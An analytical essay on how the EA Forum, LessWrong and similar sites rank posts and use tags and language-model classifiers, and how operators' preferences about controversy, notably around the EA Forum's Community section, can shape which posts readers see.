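# How operators' preferences about controversy enter AI systems that sort expert discussion

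## How posts get sorted, and what a language model adds

Researchers and practitioners in fields such as AI safety, global health and charitable giving do much of their arguing on public forums and social networks. These sites carry more posts than most visitors can read, so software decides the order in which posts appear, and few people read the posts far down the list. The software uses votes, the age of each post and labels that describe its topic. Some sites use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of the labelling.

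An operator, meaning the organisation or team that runs a site, decides which labels exist, what each one means and what happens to a post that carries it. Operators also have preferences about what readers should see more or less of, and they do not always publish them. A label reads like a plain description, but it can take away much of a post's audience. When it does, the judgement behind the label could be the author's, the readers', the operator's or something the model picked up in training, and these look alike from the outside.

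Three platforms matter most here. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Charity staff, researchers, donors and students write there. The Forum's outgoing head announced in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that she was handing it over to Toby Tremlett.

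Lightcone Infrastructure, which builds LessWrong, grew out of the site's development team, as one of its members recounts in the comments on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*. The site's writers first wrote about human reasoning and its failures, and they now include many researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Elon Musk controls X, formerly Twitter, a general social network that has released parts of its ranking code. Anyone can post there, and AI researchers, company staff and journalists argue in front of a far larger audience than either forum has.

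Until recently, LessWrong and the EA Forum ran the same code with different settings, according to *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026), which announced that the EA Forum would move to its own codebase. The following description of how LessWrong works therefore also applies, in outline, to the EA Forum.

### Votes and age

Readers of both forums vote posts up or down, and a post's karma is the weighted sum of those votes. Members who have earned a lot of karma cast heavier votes. Because karma is a net figure, it hides disagreement. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* pointed out that a post with fifty upvotes and thirty downvotes has the same karma as one with twenty upvotes and no downvotes. The commenter raised the idea of also counting the percentage of upvotes, but noted that this would push controversial posts down the page.

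Sorting by karma alone would freeze the page, since old favourites would never leave it. LessWrong's answer is a rule from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, which discounts karma as a post ages. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that site's version:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, so every post's score eventually falls towards zero, however popular the post is. When a post is published, the denominator is about 3.5. Ten hours later it is about 88, so the same number of votes gives a score about twenty-five times lower.

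The last term, "penalties," is a multiplier that doesn't depend on how many people liked the story. In 2013, Hacker News severely penalized a story that counted as "controversial" once it had 40 comments, and for a time any story with "NSA" in its headline also dropped quickly. The live site may not follow the published formula, either. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) notes that the people running the site could change the constants, and even the algorithm, while the server was running, so the rule in force might never have existed in a source file.

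In *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024), LessWrong's developers said they liked the rule for its predictability. A post becomes more visible with karma and less visible with age, so a voter knows roughly what a vote will do, although tags complicate this.

### What a tag does to a post's place

A tag is a label that groups posts by subject, such as "AI" or "Practical". On LessWrong, each reader can attach a setting to any tag, which adjusts the karma the site uses to rank posts with that tag for that reader. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* lists the options. "Hidden" removes posts with the tag from the reader's list. "Reduced" counts 50% of their karma. "Promoted" adds 25 points. Readers can also enter their own number, which is multiplied by the karma if it is below 1 and added to it if it is above 1.

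If two posts are the same age and one has 100 karma and the other 60, the first ranks higher without any filter. If a reader sets the first post's tag to "reduced", it counts as 50 and falls below the second. The first post still displays 100 karma, and no votes have changed.

Halving a post's karma shortens its time on the page by only about a quarter, assuming that karma is fixed and the site uses the Hacker News constants (LessWrong's may differ). A 100-karma post that counts as 50 ranks at ten hours old where it would otherwise have ranked at a little over fourteen. If its full karma would have kept it above some cut-off for two days, half its karma keeps it there for about 35 hours. In practice, karma isn't fixed, because a post that fewer people see also collects fewer votes, which lowers its rank further.

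The "promoted" setting adds 25 karma to a post instead of multiplying its karma. A post with 20 karma more than doubles, to 45, while one with 200 gains only an eighth, to 225. LessWrong's team would have preferred to use multiplication for both raising and lowering posts, but kept the mix of methods for historical reasons.

### Defaults

All of this gives readers control only if they open the settings. One LessWrong regular, advising a newcomer in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, recommended the filter menu and mentioned turning the AI tag down heavily. But when the EA Forum's staff urged people to use the equivalent feature, they admitted that many did not, and visitors who have not logged in cannot save a tag preference. Readers who don't set a preference get the default.

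LessWrong's operator has openly used default settings for post labels to steer attention. When posts about AI began to crowd out everything else, the team gave posts tagged "Rationality" or "World Modeling" a 10-karma bonus by default, which applied to readers who had not already configured their filters. The team announced the change and the size of the bonus, and explained that it did not want LessWrong to become a site defined by AI. Readers who disagree therefore know what to undo.

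A later default is harder to inspect. LessWrong now starts logged-in readers on a list that takes half its posts from the karma-and-age rule and half from a recommendation engine. An outside company runs the engine, which learns from what each person clicks, reads and votes on. In early tests, readers who got recommendations clicked 20 to 30% more often than the comparison group, but the developers found that the engine got those clicks by serving the most clickbait-like posts on the site. They then required that half the recommendations be more than a year old and only a fifth less than a month old, and accepted the lower click rate, as they report in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. That seems the right call, and it means that staff judged what people ought to read and enforced that judgement on the software's output.

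The EA Forum went further in 2026 with an experimental new homepage. *The Featured page* describes a list of posts picked by staff and nearly all posts above 100 karma. The old front page became a second tab called "New & Upvoted". The list mostly excludes posts about the effective altruism community, and high karma does not automatically get them in. One reader pointed out that reaching 100 karma might be harder for a post that the default page does not show.

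Defaults can also return without the user choosing them. In July 2026, after the EA Forum had begun moving to new code, a reader commenting on Etherington's announcement reported that the option to reduce certain topics had disappeared on mobile and that the old preferences would not come back.

Not every adjustment of this sort changes what people do. *Update on the home page algorithm* describes a test in which the EA Forum gave infrequent visitors a "slower" front page, with less weight on recency and more on karma, starting with a third of users. The Forum's former head later listed varying the algorithm's speed among the changes that had seemed sure to increase engagement but did surprisingly little. That finding concerns total activity, however, and a change can leave the total the same while moving readers from one kind of post to another.

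### Removed, lowered, set apart, hidden

Removal is the simplest case. A moderator deletes the post, nobody can read it, and the author usually finds out. Holding a post back before anyone sees it is similar. *Forum update new features December 2020* (2020) describes how the EA Forum, to combat spam, kept new users' posts completely hidden until a moderator had reviewed the user.

Sidelining means making a post less visible without removing it. The mildest method is to rank the post lower in the main list. Authors have trouble detecting this because every post sinks with age, and one that sinks early looks much like one that people did not care for.

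An operator can instead give a kind of post its own section. The EA Forum did this with posts about its own community. *Design changes and the Community section* explains that the change was partly for newer and logged-out visitors, many of whom the Forum's operators believed were not involved in that community. A separate section can even help a post, which stays visible longer because it competes with fewer others, but only people who look at the section will see it.

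The most drastic method short of removal is to hide posts by default. LessWrong divides posts into "Frontpage" posts and "Personal blogposts", and the main list leaves out personal blogposts unless the reader ticks a box. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including divisive topics and discussion of the LessWrong community, which the moderators generally keep off the front page. The EA Forum has had a similar category, where moderators moved posts that weren't clearly relevant to effective altruism.

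In each of these cases the post stays online, and readers can still reach it through a direct link or the author's profile page. The operator can truthfully say that it has censored nothing, even though hardly anyone saw the post.

### Two kinds of classifier

For years, authors, readers and moderators tagged posts. LessWrong brought in a language model because tags often arrived hours after a post did, so readers who had hidden the AI tag still saw new AI posts. The delay matters when ranking discounts posts by age, because a post is then most prominent in its first hours. A late tag doesn't affect the post during that period, while an automatic one applies almost from the start. Operators also have reason to automate because staff are limited; Etherington says the EA Forum has less than one full-time engineer.

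A classifier is software that assigns a post to a category. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Spotify, describes two ways to build one for content moderation, and both can also be used for tagging.

In the older method, the operator writes guidelines and people use them to label a large number of posts. A model then trains on those posts, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. The model learns the criterion, the stated rule for when a label applies, only from these examples. If the labellers disagreed, their disagreement goes into the training data. If the operator revises the guidelines, the old labels are out of date, and relabelling every post is often impractical. But a large set of examples reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and it leaves a record that someone can check.

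The newer method does not use a training set. The operator writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions that includes a definition of the category. A general-purpose language model receives the prompt along with each post. Changing the rule takes only as long as editing a sentence. A mixed method adds a few example posts to the prompt, some that belong in the category and some that don't.

This convenience has drawbacks. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed their answers because of capital letters, white space, or bullet points in place of paragraphs, none of which alters what a policy means. Because no set of labelled examples stands between the policy and the model, such details can directly affect how posts are labelled. Operators also can't easily tell whether the model interprets the policy as its writer intended without comparing its decisions with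 people's. They may also struggle to keep track of edits to a prompt, which makes it hard to explain later why a post got its label.

### Errors and thresholds

Either kind of classifier will make mistakes. A false positive is a post that gets the label without fitting the criterion, and a false negative is a post that fits the criterion but doesn't get the label. Many classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which the label applies. The invented figures below are for 1,000 posts, of which 100 fit the criterion.

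| Threshold | Fit, and labelled | Fit, but missed (false negatives) | Do not fit, but labelled (false positives) | Do not fit, and left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

At the lower threshold the classifier is right about 945 posts in 1,000, but 45 of the 135 posts it labels, or one in three, should not carry the label. This happens whenever the category is small, because even a low error rate among the 900 other posts produces many wrong labels. The totals also don't show which posts were mislabeled. The accuracy figure would be the same whether the 45 errors were a nuisance spread at random over every subject or fell mostly on criticism, in which case the forum would be sidelining its critics.

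Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes most of the false positives but leaves 30 posts unlabelled that should have been labelled. A false positive loses an author readers, while a false negative shows readers a kind of post they wanted to avoid. Neither threshold is correct in itself, and an operator that minds a stray quarrel on the front page more than a mislabelled essay will choose the lower one. A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but a line in the prompt such as "if in doubt, apply the label" has the same effect as lowering one. The operator can make any of these choices without changing the published criterion.

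## Why an operator would want controversy to take up less space

An operator preference is whatever the people who run a site want readers to see more or less of, whether or not they announce it. Every operator has some, because someone has to choose the rule that decides what goes at the top of the page. Most are uncontentious, such as a charity forum's preference for posts about charity over advertisements for shoes. A wish to see less controversy is harder to judge, partly because operators rarely write it down in that form.

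### Topic, controversy, tone and quality

An operator's preference can concern a post's topic, its quality (how well it informs and reasons), its tone (how the author writes), or its controversy (how much readers disagree and how heated they get). For example, a polite and careful audit showing that a well-known charity overstated its results is calm in tone and high in quality, but it will probably start a heated argument in the comments.

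An operator that dislikes quarrels could write a rule against them, as Hacker News did when it penalized stories that had drawn 40 comments. But such a rule is awkward on a site meant for serious argument, because it punishes authors for other people's comments and lets anyone bury a post by quarrelling with it. A rule about tone leads to disputes over whether a sentence was rude, and a rule about quality requires staff to grade members' work. A rule about topic looks neutral by comparison, and a moderator can usually apply it by reading the post. An operator worried about quarrels therefore has reason to write a rule about the subject people quarrel about most.

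The EA Forum's Community label, which covers posts about the effective altruism movement itself, works partly in this way. In *The Frontpage/Community distinction*, a 2019 reference post, the Forum's staff said they sorted posts by topic, not perceived quality. But they also wrote that a post was more likely to reach the front page if it set out facts and considerations "rather than trying to persuade", which is a matter of tone.

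A later definition, on the label's own page on the EA Forum, has four tests, and a post needs to meet only one:

- It is about effective altruism as a cultural phenomenon, as opposed to a project of doing good.
- It is about norms, attitudes or practices that the author would like to see more or less of in the community.
- It would be irrelevant to someone who wants to do good effectively but has no interest in the community.
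- It concerns "an ongoing conversation, scandal or discourse" that would not matter to someone who doesn't care about the community.

The fourth test is still nominally about topic, but a scandal is a kind of controversy, so a moderator can't apply the test without noticing that people are arguing.

The staff openly wanted discussion to be less heated. In a comment on *The 'community' tag is problematic* (Arepo, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on the label, quoted a July 2023 explanation that the aim was to stop community posts from suffocating other discussions and to make the Forum feel less "on-edge/anxiety-inducing". The criterion makes clear the first aim, which is about topic, but not the second, which is about controversy.

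Topic is a rough stand-in for controversy. The labelled posts that Arepo lists include an announcement that 10,000 people had pledged to give away a tenth of their income, which is unlikely to cause an argument. But a bitter dispute over whether a health charity's programme works doesn't fit the label.

In *Jan Kulveit's quick takes*, Kulveit wrote that he found it increasingly hard to believe that posts were labelled by topic, as the published principle stated. His essay about what people mean by "charity" had received the label, although he considered it to be about ideas and not the movement's people or organisations. He suggested that moderators might simply want people to "think less about this", and warned that the fourth test, read broadly, could come to mean "any controversy or criticism".

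Staff later took the label off his essay. One disputed label doesn't establish a motive, especially since a language model was doing most of the labelling by then. His warning about the wording is stronger than his suspicion about motives, because if a test is vague enough, a labeller with no motive can produce the pattern he was complaining about.

### From a separate page to a collapsed section

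In 2019 community posts had a separate page. The staff wanted newcomers to see the movement's core ideas before discussions that might seem insular or confusing, and they wanted to let regular readers choose between quite different kinds of material. The front page was for posts that were likely to stay relevant for five or ten years and made no significant reference to particular organisations, people or events. The Community page was for updates from organisations, criticism of organisations, and complaints that the movement wasn't welcoming enough. Moderators decided where each post went. If a comment brought Community topics onto a front-page post, they removed it and sent its author the text and the reasons for removing it.

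At the time, the Forum's software could only show or hide a kind of post entirely. When tag filters arrived, the staff replaced the separate Community page with a Community tag that had a default weighting. *How to use the Forum*, the guide in force until April 2022, gives the weighting as −25. A community post was ranked as if it had 25 less karma, so it appeared on the front page only if it had a lot of upvotes.

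As the Forum grew, posts collected more karma, so a fixed deduction of 25 mattered less. In June 2022 the staff switched to percentages. They announced a reduction of 25% for existing accounts that had never adjusted the setting, and 50% for new accounts and logged-out visitors. *Import your EAG(x) info to your profile & other new features* (2022), that month's round-up, described the change as keeping up with the Forum's growth. The switch also changed which community posts lost the most.

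| Actual karma | Karma used for ranking, old rule (−25) | New rule, existing accounts (−25%) | New rule, new and logged-out readers (−50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 175 | 150 | 100 |

For every kind of reader, the new rule ranked a community post with 40 karma higher than the old rule had, and one with 200 karma lower. It moved the penalty from obscure community posts to popular ones, which are more likely to be the ones many people are arguing about.

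Staff accounts of which users got which default percentage don't match. One version in the revision history of the tag's EA Forum page lists 50% for anyone who had never changed the setting, with or without an account. In early 2023 the team wrote that it had mistakenly left existing users' settings unchanged. An ordinary reader would have struggled to tell what the default did.

In January 2023 two members of the team, Lizka and Ben, published an argument that karma overrates posts with wide appeal. The team then proposed two layouts, a separate tab and a section lower on the front page, and asked users to vote on the plan. On 10 February Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023), in *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*, announced a month's trial of the section. Community posts were removed from the main list and three were shown further down the page. Comments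 on Community posts no longer appeared in the recent discussion feed.

Readers could reverse both changes in their settings, but authors couldn't, because only moderators and their helpers could add or remove the tag. In the announcement, the team explained that it was "a bit worried" that people would try to keep their posts out of the section. This suggests that the team expected authors to see the tag as a disadvantage.

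The February definition of the "Community" tag covered posts "primarily impactful via the EA community as a phenomenon", meaning posts that matter mainly through their effect on the movement and offer little to a field of research or an organisation outside it. Users found this hard to apply. One asked how the tag differed from the "Building effective altruism" tag.

Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) conceded in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* that the outline had been unclear, and shared revised guidance for moderators, based partly on their feedback. They had also made a quiz to help people label consistently, but offered it only on request because it had flaws. They called the whole arrangement "a sort of bandaid". After positive feedback on the trial, they kept the section and collapsed it by default, so readers had to expand it to see the posts.

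### The argument that karma overrates some topics

The case for the section runs as follows:

1. Votes reward posts that interest many people over posts that interest a few people a lot.
2. Nearly everyone on the Forum has a view about community matters.
3. Posts about the community therefore get more attention than readers endorse when they think about it.
4. Readers rarely change default settings.
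5. So the operator should change the default.

#### Votes and the size of the audience

Votes favour posts that many people feel able to judge. Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers and all votes weigh the same. Only 50 readers know enough about forecasting to judge a technical post on it, and 45 of them upvote it while nobody downvotes it, so it gets 45 karma. 600 readers feel able to judge a complaint about a conference, and 200 upvote it while 100 downvote it. The complaint gets 100 karma, even though a third of its voters disliked it, and then stays on the page longer and collects more votes. The Forum showed a similar pattern in 2022, when all ten of the highest-karma posts were about the community, although community posts as a whole received less than a third of the year's karma.

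One commenter answered that this might be fine, because a high score shows general readers that a post is interesting and accessible, and most voters aren't qualified to judge niche work anyway. Lizka replied that karma didn't have to measure quality, but since it was mainly used to order the front page, it needed to track, to some extent, what was useful to read. That seems right. The claim about breadth also holds up well, and it applies to any subject with broad appeal, not only the community.

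#### Whether community is the right category

The team looked at posts it thought had benefited from the effect and found that almost all were about the community. This is weak evidence, because the team started from posts it already suspected. The team's favourite example raises a bigger problem. It argued that a post about the Forum's fonts would attract far more opinions than one about the use of randomised trials, because everyone can see a font.

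A commenter objected to the word "bikeshedding", which means spending time on trivial things because everyone understands them. The commenter feared that the word could help shut down real debates, especially those that newer members started. Lizka replied by comparing fonts with fact-checking. Both are questions about how to run the Forum, but fact-checking is probably more important and may get less attention because it is harder to discuss.

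This is a good reply about karma, but it weakens the case for the label. Both posts in the example are about the community, and the font post wins because it is easy. A Community label sidelines both, and they still compete on karma inside the section, now for one of three places. The team wrote that it wanted difficult community questions to get the attention they needed, but separating all community posts from everything else doesn't help the difficult ones compete with the easy ones.

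#### What readers endorse

For over a year, users had been telling the team that they got drawn into discussions they didn't think were important, or missed useful posts on narrower subjects. Some didn't want to show the Forum to newcomers because it seemed preoccupied with itself. (The team said it had invented the sample complaints it published, to convey the gist.) One commenter said their ideal self would read technical posts, but they actually read community posts because those took less energy.

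A user replying to the announcement by Lizka and colleagues in February read the same behaviour differently. If people gravitate towards posts about the community, the user argued, that shows what matters to them and what is on their minds. Moving those conversations elsewhere would, in the user's view, make people feel silenced and miss a chance to improve things. Another user asked what right the staff had to decide which posts were more important. A third pointed out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, ranked building effective altruism third on its list of the most pressing problems.

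The team answered that it didn't need to rank anything, because whatever the community cares about, topics that are easier to discuss will get more engagement than their value to readers warrants. It also disclosed that several members thought the average user should spend a bit more time on specific causes and a bit less on the community. The team worried that this view was biasing it, though it did not see the view as a key motive. In the 2025 discussion under Arepo's post, Lizka recalled fearing that biases had tainted the decision, and once calling a colleague to check that they both still endorsed the approach.

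The team deserves credit for the disclosure, but its answer addresses only part of the objection. The mechanism explains why an easy topic gets more attention than a harder one of equal value, but not how much more. An operator therefore can't use the argument to decide whether to remove 25% of a post's karma, remove 50%, or move the post out of the list. Someone has to decide how much attention the subject deserves, and the objectors were asking who that should be.

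People can also regret discussions that their community needs. A reader may sincerely regret an evening spent on a dispute about how an organisation handled a complaint, but the movement may still be better off because enough people spent that evening on it. The staff were aware of this. The first worry they listed was that the community might lose important conversations because of the change, including ones that keep its key institutions accountable. They planned to keep the section prominent and to go on including top community posts in the Forum's email digest. Collapsing the section a month later is hard to reconcile with the plan to keep it prominent.

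#### Defaults and inertia

The claim that readers rarely change defaults has the best support. Most people didn't change the topic filters, no matter how often the staff promoted them. In a write-up of a 2023 user survey, Sarah Cheng of the Forum team estimated that about half of all traffic came from logged-out visits, which always get the default.

When someone asked supporters of the change why they didn't just hide community posts for themselves, one admitted to being lazy but also gave a better reason, which was wanting to read what other people were discussing. This is a real argument for changing everyone's page at once, because a new default might shift the discussion in a way that a private filter doesn't.

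Inertia is less useful evidence of what readers want. As another commenter noted, people who leave a filter alone may like what they see, or they may not know the filter exists. People who never changed the old default are also unlikely to change the new one, so a low opt-out rate after the change can't show that they agree with it.

#### Whether a separate section follows

By early 2023 the staff had tried several milder measures. They had advertised the filters, lowered the weight of community posts for some readers and begun picking out good posts by hand. They had also opened subject-specific subforums, which hardly anyone used.

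Commenters suggested other remedies. One was to cap the number of community posts on the front page. Another was to make each vote on a community post count for less, because authors would otherwise keep earning the karma that made those posts attractive to write. A third was to rank posts within each subject and then combine the rankings, so that the week's best forecasting post could appear next to the week's biggest argument. This would address audience size directly without singling out one subject for demotion, but it would still depend on accurate tags and would reward authors for choosing obscure ones.

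The separate section was simpler. There is a good case for correcting karma somehow, but a much weaker one for doing it with a label on one subject, unless the operator also wants that subject to be less prominent because of the arguments it causes.

### Organisations and their critics

Some readers worried about missing updates from the movement's own organisations, many of which now went into the Community section. The staff considered exempting these posts but decided against it. Lizka and colleagues explained in March that an exemption would have treated posts by organisations differently from posts criticising them.

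If a group that trains community organisers published its annual review and a former employee replied in a separate post that the figures were misleading, the exemption would put the review in the main list and the reply in a collapsed section below it. The organisation would get the larger audience without anyone having decided to suppress the critic. To prevent this, the staff rejected the exemption even though readers had asked for it as a convenience, which is evidence against the idea that they designed the label to protect institutions.

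The rule leaves the two sides unequal in practice, because an organisation can also reach people through its newsletter and events, while a lone critic may have only the Forum. Announcements from projects that weren't focused on the community, such as a newly founded charity, stayed in the main list instead of moving to the section. For the rule to treat both sides equally in those cases, criticism of those projects' work has to stay in the main list too.

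One user replying to the February announcement worried that if most posts tagged "Criticism of effective altruism" also counted as Community, the Forum would automatically be giving criticism "second-class status". Treating an organisation and its critics alike doesn't answer this worry, because a movement's critics write about the movement more often than malaria researchers do.

### Did the FTX scandal drive the change?

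FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. It collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud, and the Forum filled with posts about what the movement should have noticed. The Forum added its Community section three months later.

Arepo claimed in 2025 that the tag originally separated out posts about the scandal but now pushed down other posts without that justification. Several people who had been involved disagreed. Lizka replied that much of the thinking, and the earlier attempts, came before the collapse. Julia Wise, a former moderator, pointed to an archived 2019 copy of the Forum that had community posts on a separate page. Lorenzo Buonanno, also a former moderator, understood the tag as separating effective altruism as doing good from effective altruism as a particular group of people.

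Arepo then conceded that the memory about FTX specifically was probably wrong. But nearly all the posts Buonanno had cited dated from the six months after the collapse, when several other controversies followed in quick succession. Arepo still thought the changes amounted to a strategy for making controversy less prominent, and doubted that this strategy suited calmer times.

A participant in the discussion with Kulveit made a similar case with less suspicion, arguing that the change was a response both to FTX and to users, who were exhausted and wanted to get back to their causes. The participant also thought that no one had ever fully accounted for the damage from FTX and that the section treated a symptom.

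The scandal didn't create the label or the wish to make community posts less prominent, because both came before it. The separate page existed in 2019, the 25-karma deduction was in place before April 2022, and the staff introduced percentage reductions that June. The scandal may also have affected the timing and severity of the last step. Going from a percentage reduction to removal from the main list was a big change, and the staff made it while the Forum was unusually tense. The mood probably played some part, but nothing the staff published shows how large.

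The early dates don't show that the policy was only about topic, either. The complaints the team had heard since before FTX collapsed included worries about emotionally charged posts, which drew people in against their better judgement, so the wish for less controversy also predated the collapse. In a reply to Kulveit, Cheng said she expected the Forum to see major scandals again and thought it would handle them worse without the section.

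### LessWrong's ten points

LessWrong addressed a similar problem more mildly, by giving posts tagged "Rationality" or "World Modeling" a default bonus. Ten extra points noticeably lift a post with 20 karma but hardly matter for one with 200. By comparison, the EA Forum's 50% reduction took 100 points from a community post with 200 karma.

The two operators also gave different reasons. In *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, the LessWrong team said that much of the AI work crowding out other posts was valuable progress on what was arguably the world's most important problem. It still promoted posts on rationality and world modeling, as "a signal and reminder" of the site's core values. The team also hoped that broad study would help people solve AI alignment, though it admitted that it wasn't the best-qualified judge of that.

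The EA Forum's staff also announced their changes, at greater length and with more discussion of what might go wrong, but they tended to describe the section as a repair. Cheng told Kulveit that the intention was essentially to "correct" how much attention community posts were getting, because sorting by karma and age had overweighted them. An operator can only correct the amount of attention if it has an idea of the right amount, which karma can't supply. That idea is a preference, and readers may not notice it when the change is called a correction. LessWrong's team said what it wanted the site to be, so readers could disagree with its preference directly.

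### When a preference is legitimate

An operator can legitimately prefer a calmer front page if it declares that preference, applies it evenly and lets readers reverse it. People can only argue with a preference they know about. If the preference affects one side of a dispute more than the other, the operator is taking a side. And if the operator misjudges what readers want, the mistake does them less harm when they can undo it.

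The EA Forum was fairly open about its preference in 2023. The staff published the change, their reasons for it and their doubts about their own impartiality. But an author who reads the four tests on the label's page will learn about scandals and ongoing discourse, not that part of the aim was to make the site less stressful. That aim can tip the decision in an unclear case.

Refusing to exempt organisations was a serious attempt to be even-handed, but it works only if labellers apply the rule to every post. Two posts about funding for university groups went unlabelled until Kulveit complained. Cheng then agreed that they were community posts and tagged them.

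The EA Forum still puts community posts in a separate section of its homepage, which readers can hide. In 2023, logged-in readers who knew about the section could use a filter to return the posts to the main list, but logged-out visitors could only expand the section. Authors could change a post's label only by persuading a moderator that it was wrong.

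## How an operator's preference gets into the labels

The published criterion only partly determines which posts get a label. Someone also chooses the model, writes its instructions, picks its examples and decides which of its mistakes to fix. A preference for a calmer page can affect any of these choices even if the published criterion stays the same.

### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when an operator's preference affects a label in a way the stated criterion does not call for. One can test for a leak by imagining the same post and criterion with a different operator that doesn't mind arguments. If the post would lose its label, the first operator's preference has leaked.

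Suppose the careful audit showing that a well-known charity overstated its results appears on a site whose criterion covers only posts about the site's own community. The audit doesn't meet the criterion, but it gets the label anyway. This could be a leak, for example because the operator told the model to label anything likely to start a quarrel. If the operator had published that instruction as part of the criterion, applying the label would be a declared editorial policy, which authors would know about even if they objected to it.

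The label might also have nothing to do with the operator's wishes. The model might have learned in training to associate criticism with infighting, a bias that would make it mislabel the audit under any operator. Or it might have made a random error, which affects praise as often as criticism and may disappear if the model labels the post again.

An outsider can't tell from one mislabelled post which of these happened. That takes either a large set of labelled posts or a look at the operator's settings. The hardest case is an operator that notices a bias in its model and leaves it alone because it likes the result. This counts as a leak because another operator would have fixed the bias, but there is no instruction to find.

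### From a post to a label

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the basic procedure in a study from Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. In slightly simplified form:

q = instruction + policy + content

apply the label if P(label | q) ≥ τ

The instruction describes the task. The policy contains the criterion and whatever else the operator wrote about it. The model reads the instruction, the policy and the content, and estimates P, the probability that the label fits. The threshold is τ.

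Suppose the model gives a post a score of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the post stays in the main list. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.4, the site sidelines the post, although nobody has changed the post, the criterion or the model.

The content can include more than the post. Liu and colleagues' example prompt has slots for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. If a forum supplied these details, the author's reputation could influence a label that is supposed to be about topic.

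The operator controls everything in the formula except what the author wrote. Outside the formula, it also decides what happens to a post that gets the label and which labels a person checks afterwards.

### The category that carries the penalty

Even if a model applied every label correctly, the operator's preference would still determine which labels reduce an author's readership. The EA Forum takes a post out of its main list for having the Community label, but not for having a label for global health or AI safety.

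The penalty can also influence the labelling, because whoever decides an unclear case knows how the label will affect the post. The Forum's staff said they had reserved the tag for administrators to stop users from adding it to posts they wanted to move down or removing it from posts they wanted to move up. This is a sensible precaution, but the staff face the same temptation to label posts according to where they want them to rank.

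The Forum's new homepage makes the Community label matter more. In *The Featured page*, Tremlett explained that posts above 100 karma got onto the page automatically so that moderators' "biases, blindspots or unpopular opinions" couldn't keep particular kinds of post out. But this safeguard doesn't cover posts with the Community label or three other kinds of post, including announcements and updates from organisations. Those posts appear on the page only if a moderator chooses them.

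Tremlett guessed that many critiques of the Forum and its owner, the Centre for Effective Altruism, would not qualify, because they would be "firmly community posts". A good critique arguing that someone should fund or found an alternative would qualify, since it could change where money goes. He asked readers to tell him if they disagreed. Most of this is openly declared policy, but it means that posts criticising the moderators' employer lack the safeguard against moderators' biases if they get the label.

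### The wording of the criterion

The criterion that authors read may be worded differently from the one in the model's prompt. Even when the two mean the same thing, the difference in wording can change the labels.

Palla and colleagues tested this with 2,115 requests that people had typed into a music platform to create playlists. The platform's moderators had helped label each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule, such as the one on hate or self-harm. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles. One version had different punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was wordy, and one was written for human labellers.

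The structured prompt was the most accurate and the wordy one the least. The prompt with altered punctuation and the concise prompt were almost equally accurate, averaging 78.90% and 78.97% over five runs, a difference well within chance. But they gave different answers for some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from category to category.

An operator could therefore try several wordings and, whenever equally accurate ones label particular posts differently, keep the one whose results it likes best. It could then truthfully report that it had chosen among the most accurate prompts. The requests were short and the model is now old, so the size of the effect may be quite different with a long essay and a current model.

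Leaving out a definition also affects the labels. In *Using AI To Tag And Categorize Forum Posts*, a discussion on the support site of the forum software company Discourse, someone described running an automatic tagger for a few days without tag descriptions. The tagger put "how-to" on some questions that merely asked how to do something, and "moderation" on posts that used the word but weren't really about it. A model given only the word "Community" could make the same mistake with any post that mentions effective altruists.

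Category names can also imply a judgement. Discourse's *AI triage* reproduces an early version of a prompt for OpenAI's developer forum that had a model sort newcomers' first posts into "ok" and "bad". The tests for "ok" were mostly about topic, such as whether the post related to OpenAI's products or to AI in general. Because the model had only two labels, it could label a post "bad" just for being off topic.

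An operator can also put a clause about controversy directly into the rule. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote) that might stir up hostility between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk. To simulate a change of policy, the researchers then added four exemptions, which lowered the risk level of posts that met them. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts, one in five.

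One of the exemptions covers posts that explain the law or how to avoid risks, but only if they don't connect the subject to real events or public controversies. A post explaining how courts divide property after a divorce could qualify, but not if it mentioned a divorce in the news. An operator that published this condition would be declaring its preference, but if it published only a rule against "hostility between men and women" and kept the condition in the prompt, the preference would affect the labels without being disclosed.

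### Past decisions

A model that learns from earlier decisions picks up whatever the people who made them were doing, including things that nobody wrote down.

According to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, LessWrong's automatic tagger acts through a special account called TagWrong, so anyone who looks at a post's tag history can see that software applied the tag. It handles six broad tags, including "Community". The developers were impressed with its accuracy but said a shortage of training data kept them from adding more tags. Most tags were missing from many older posts that should have had them, and the records didn't show whether someone had rejected a tag or never considered it.

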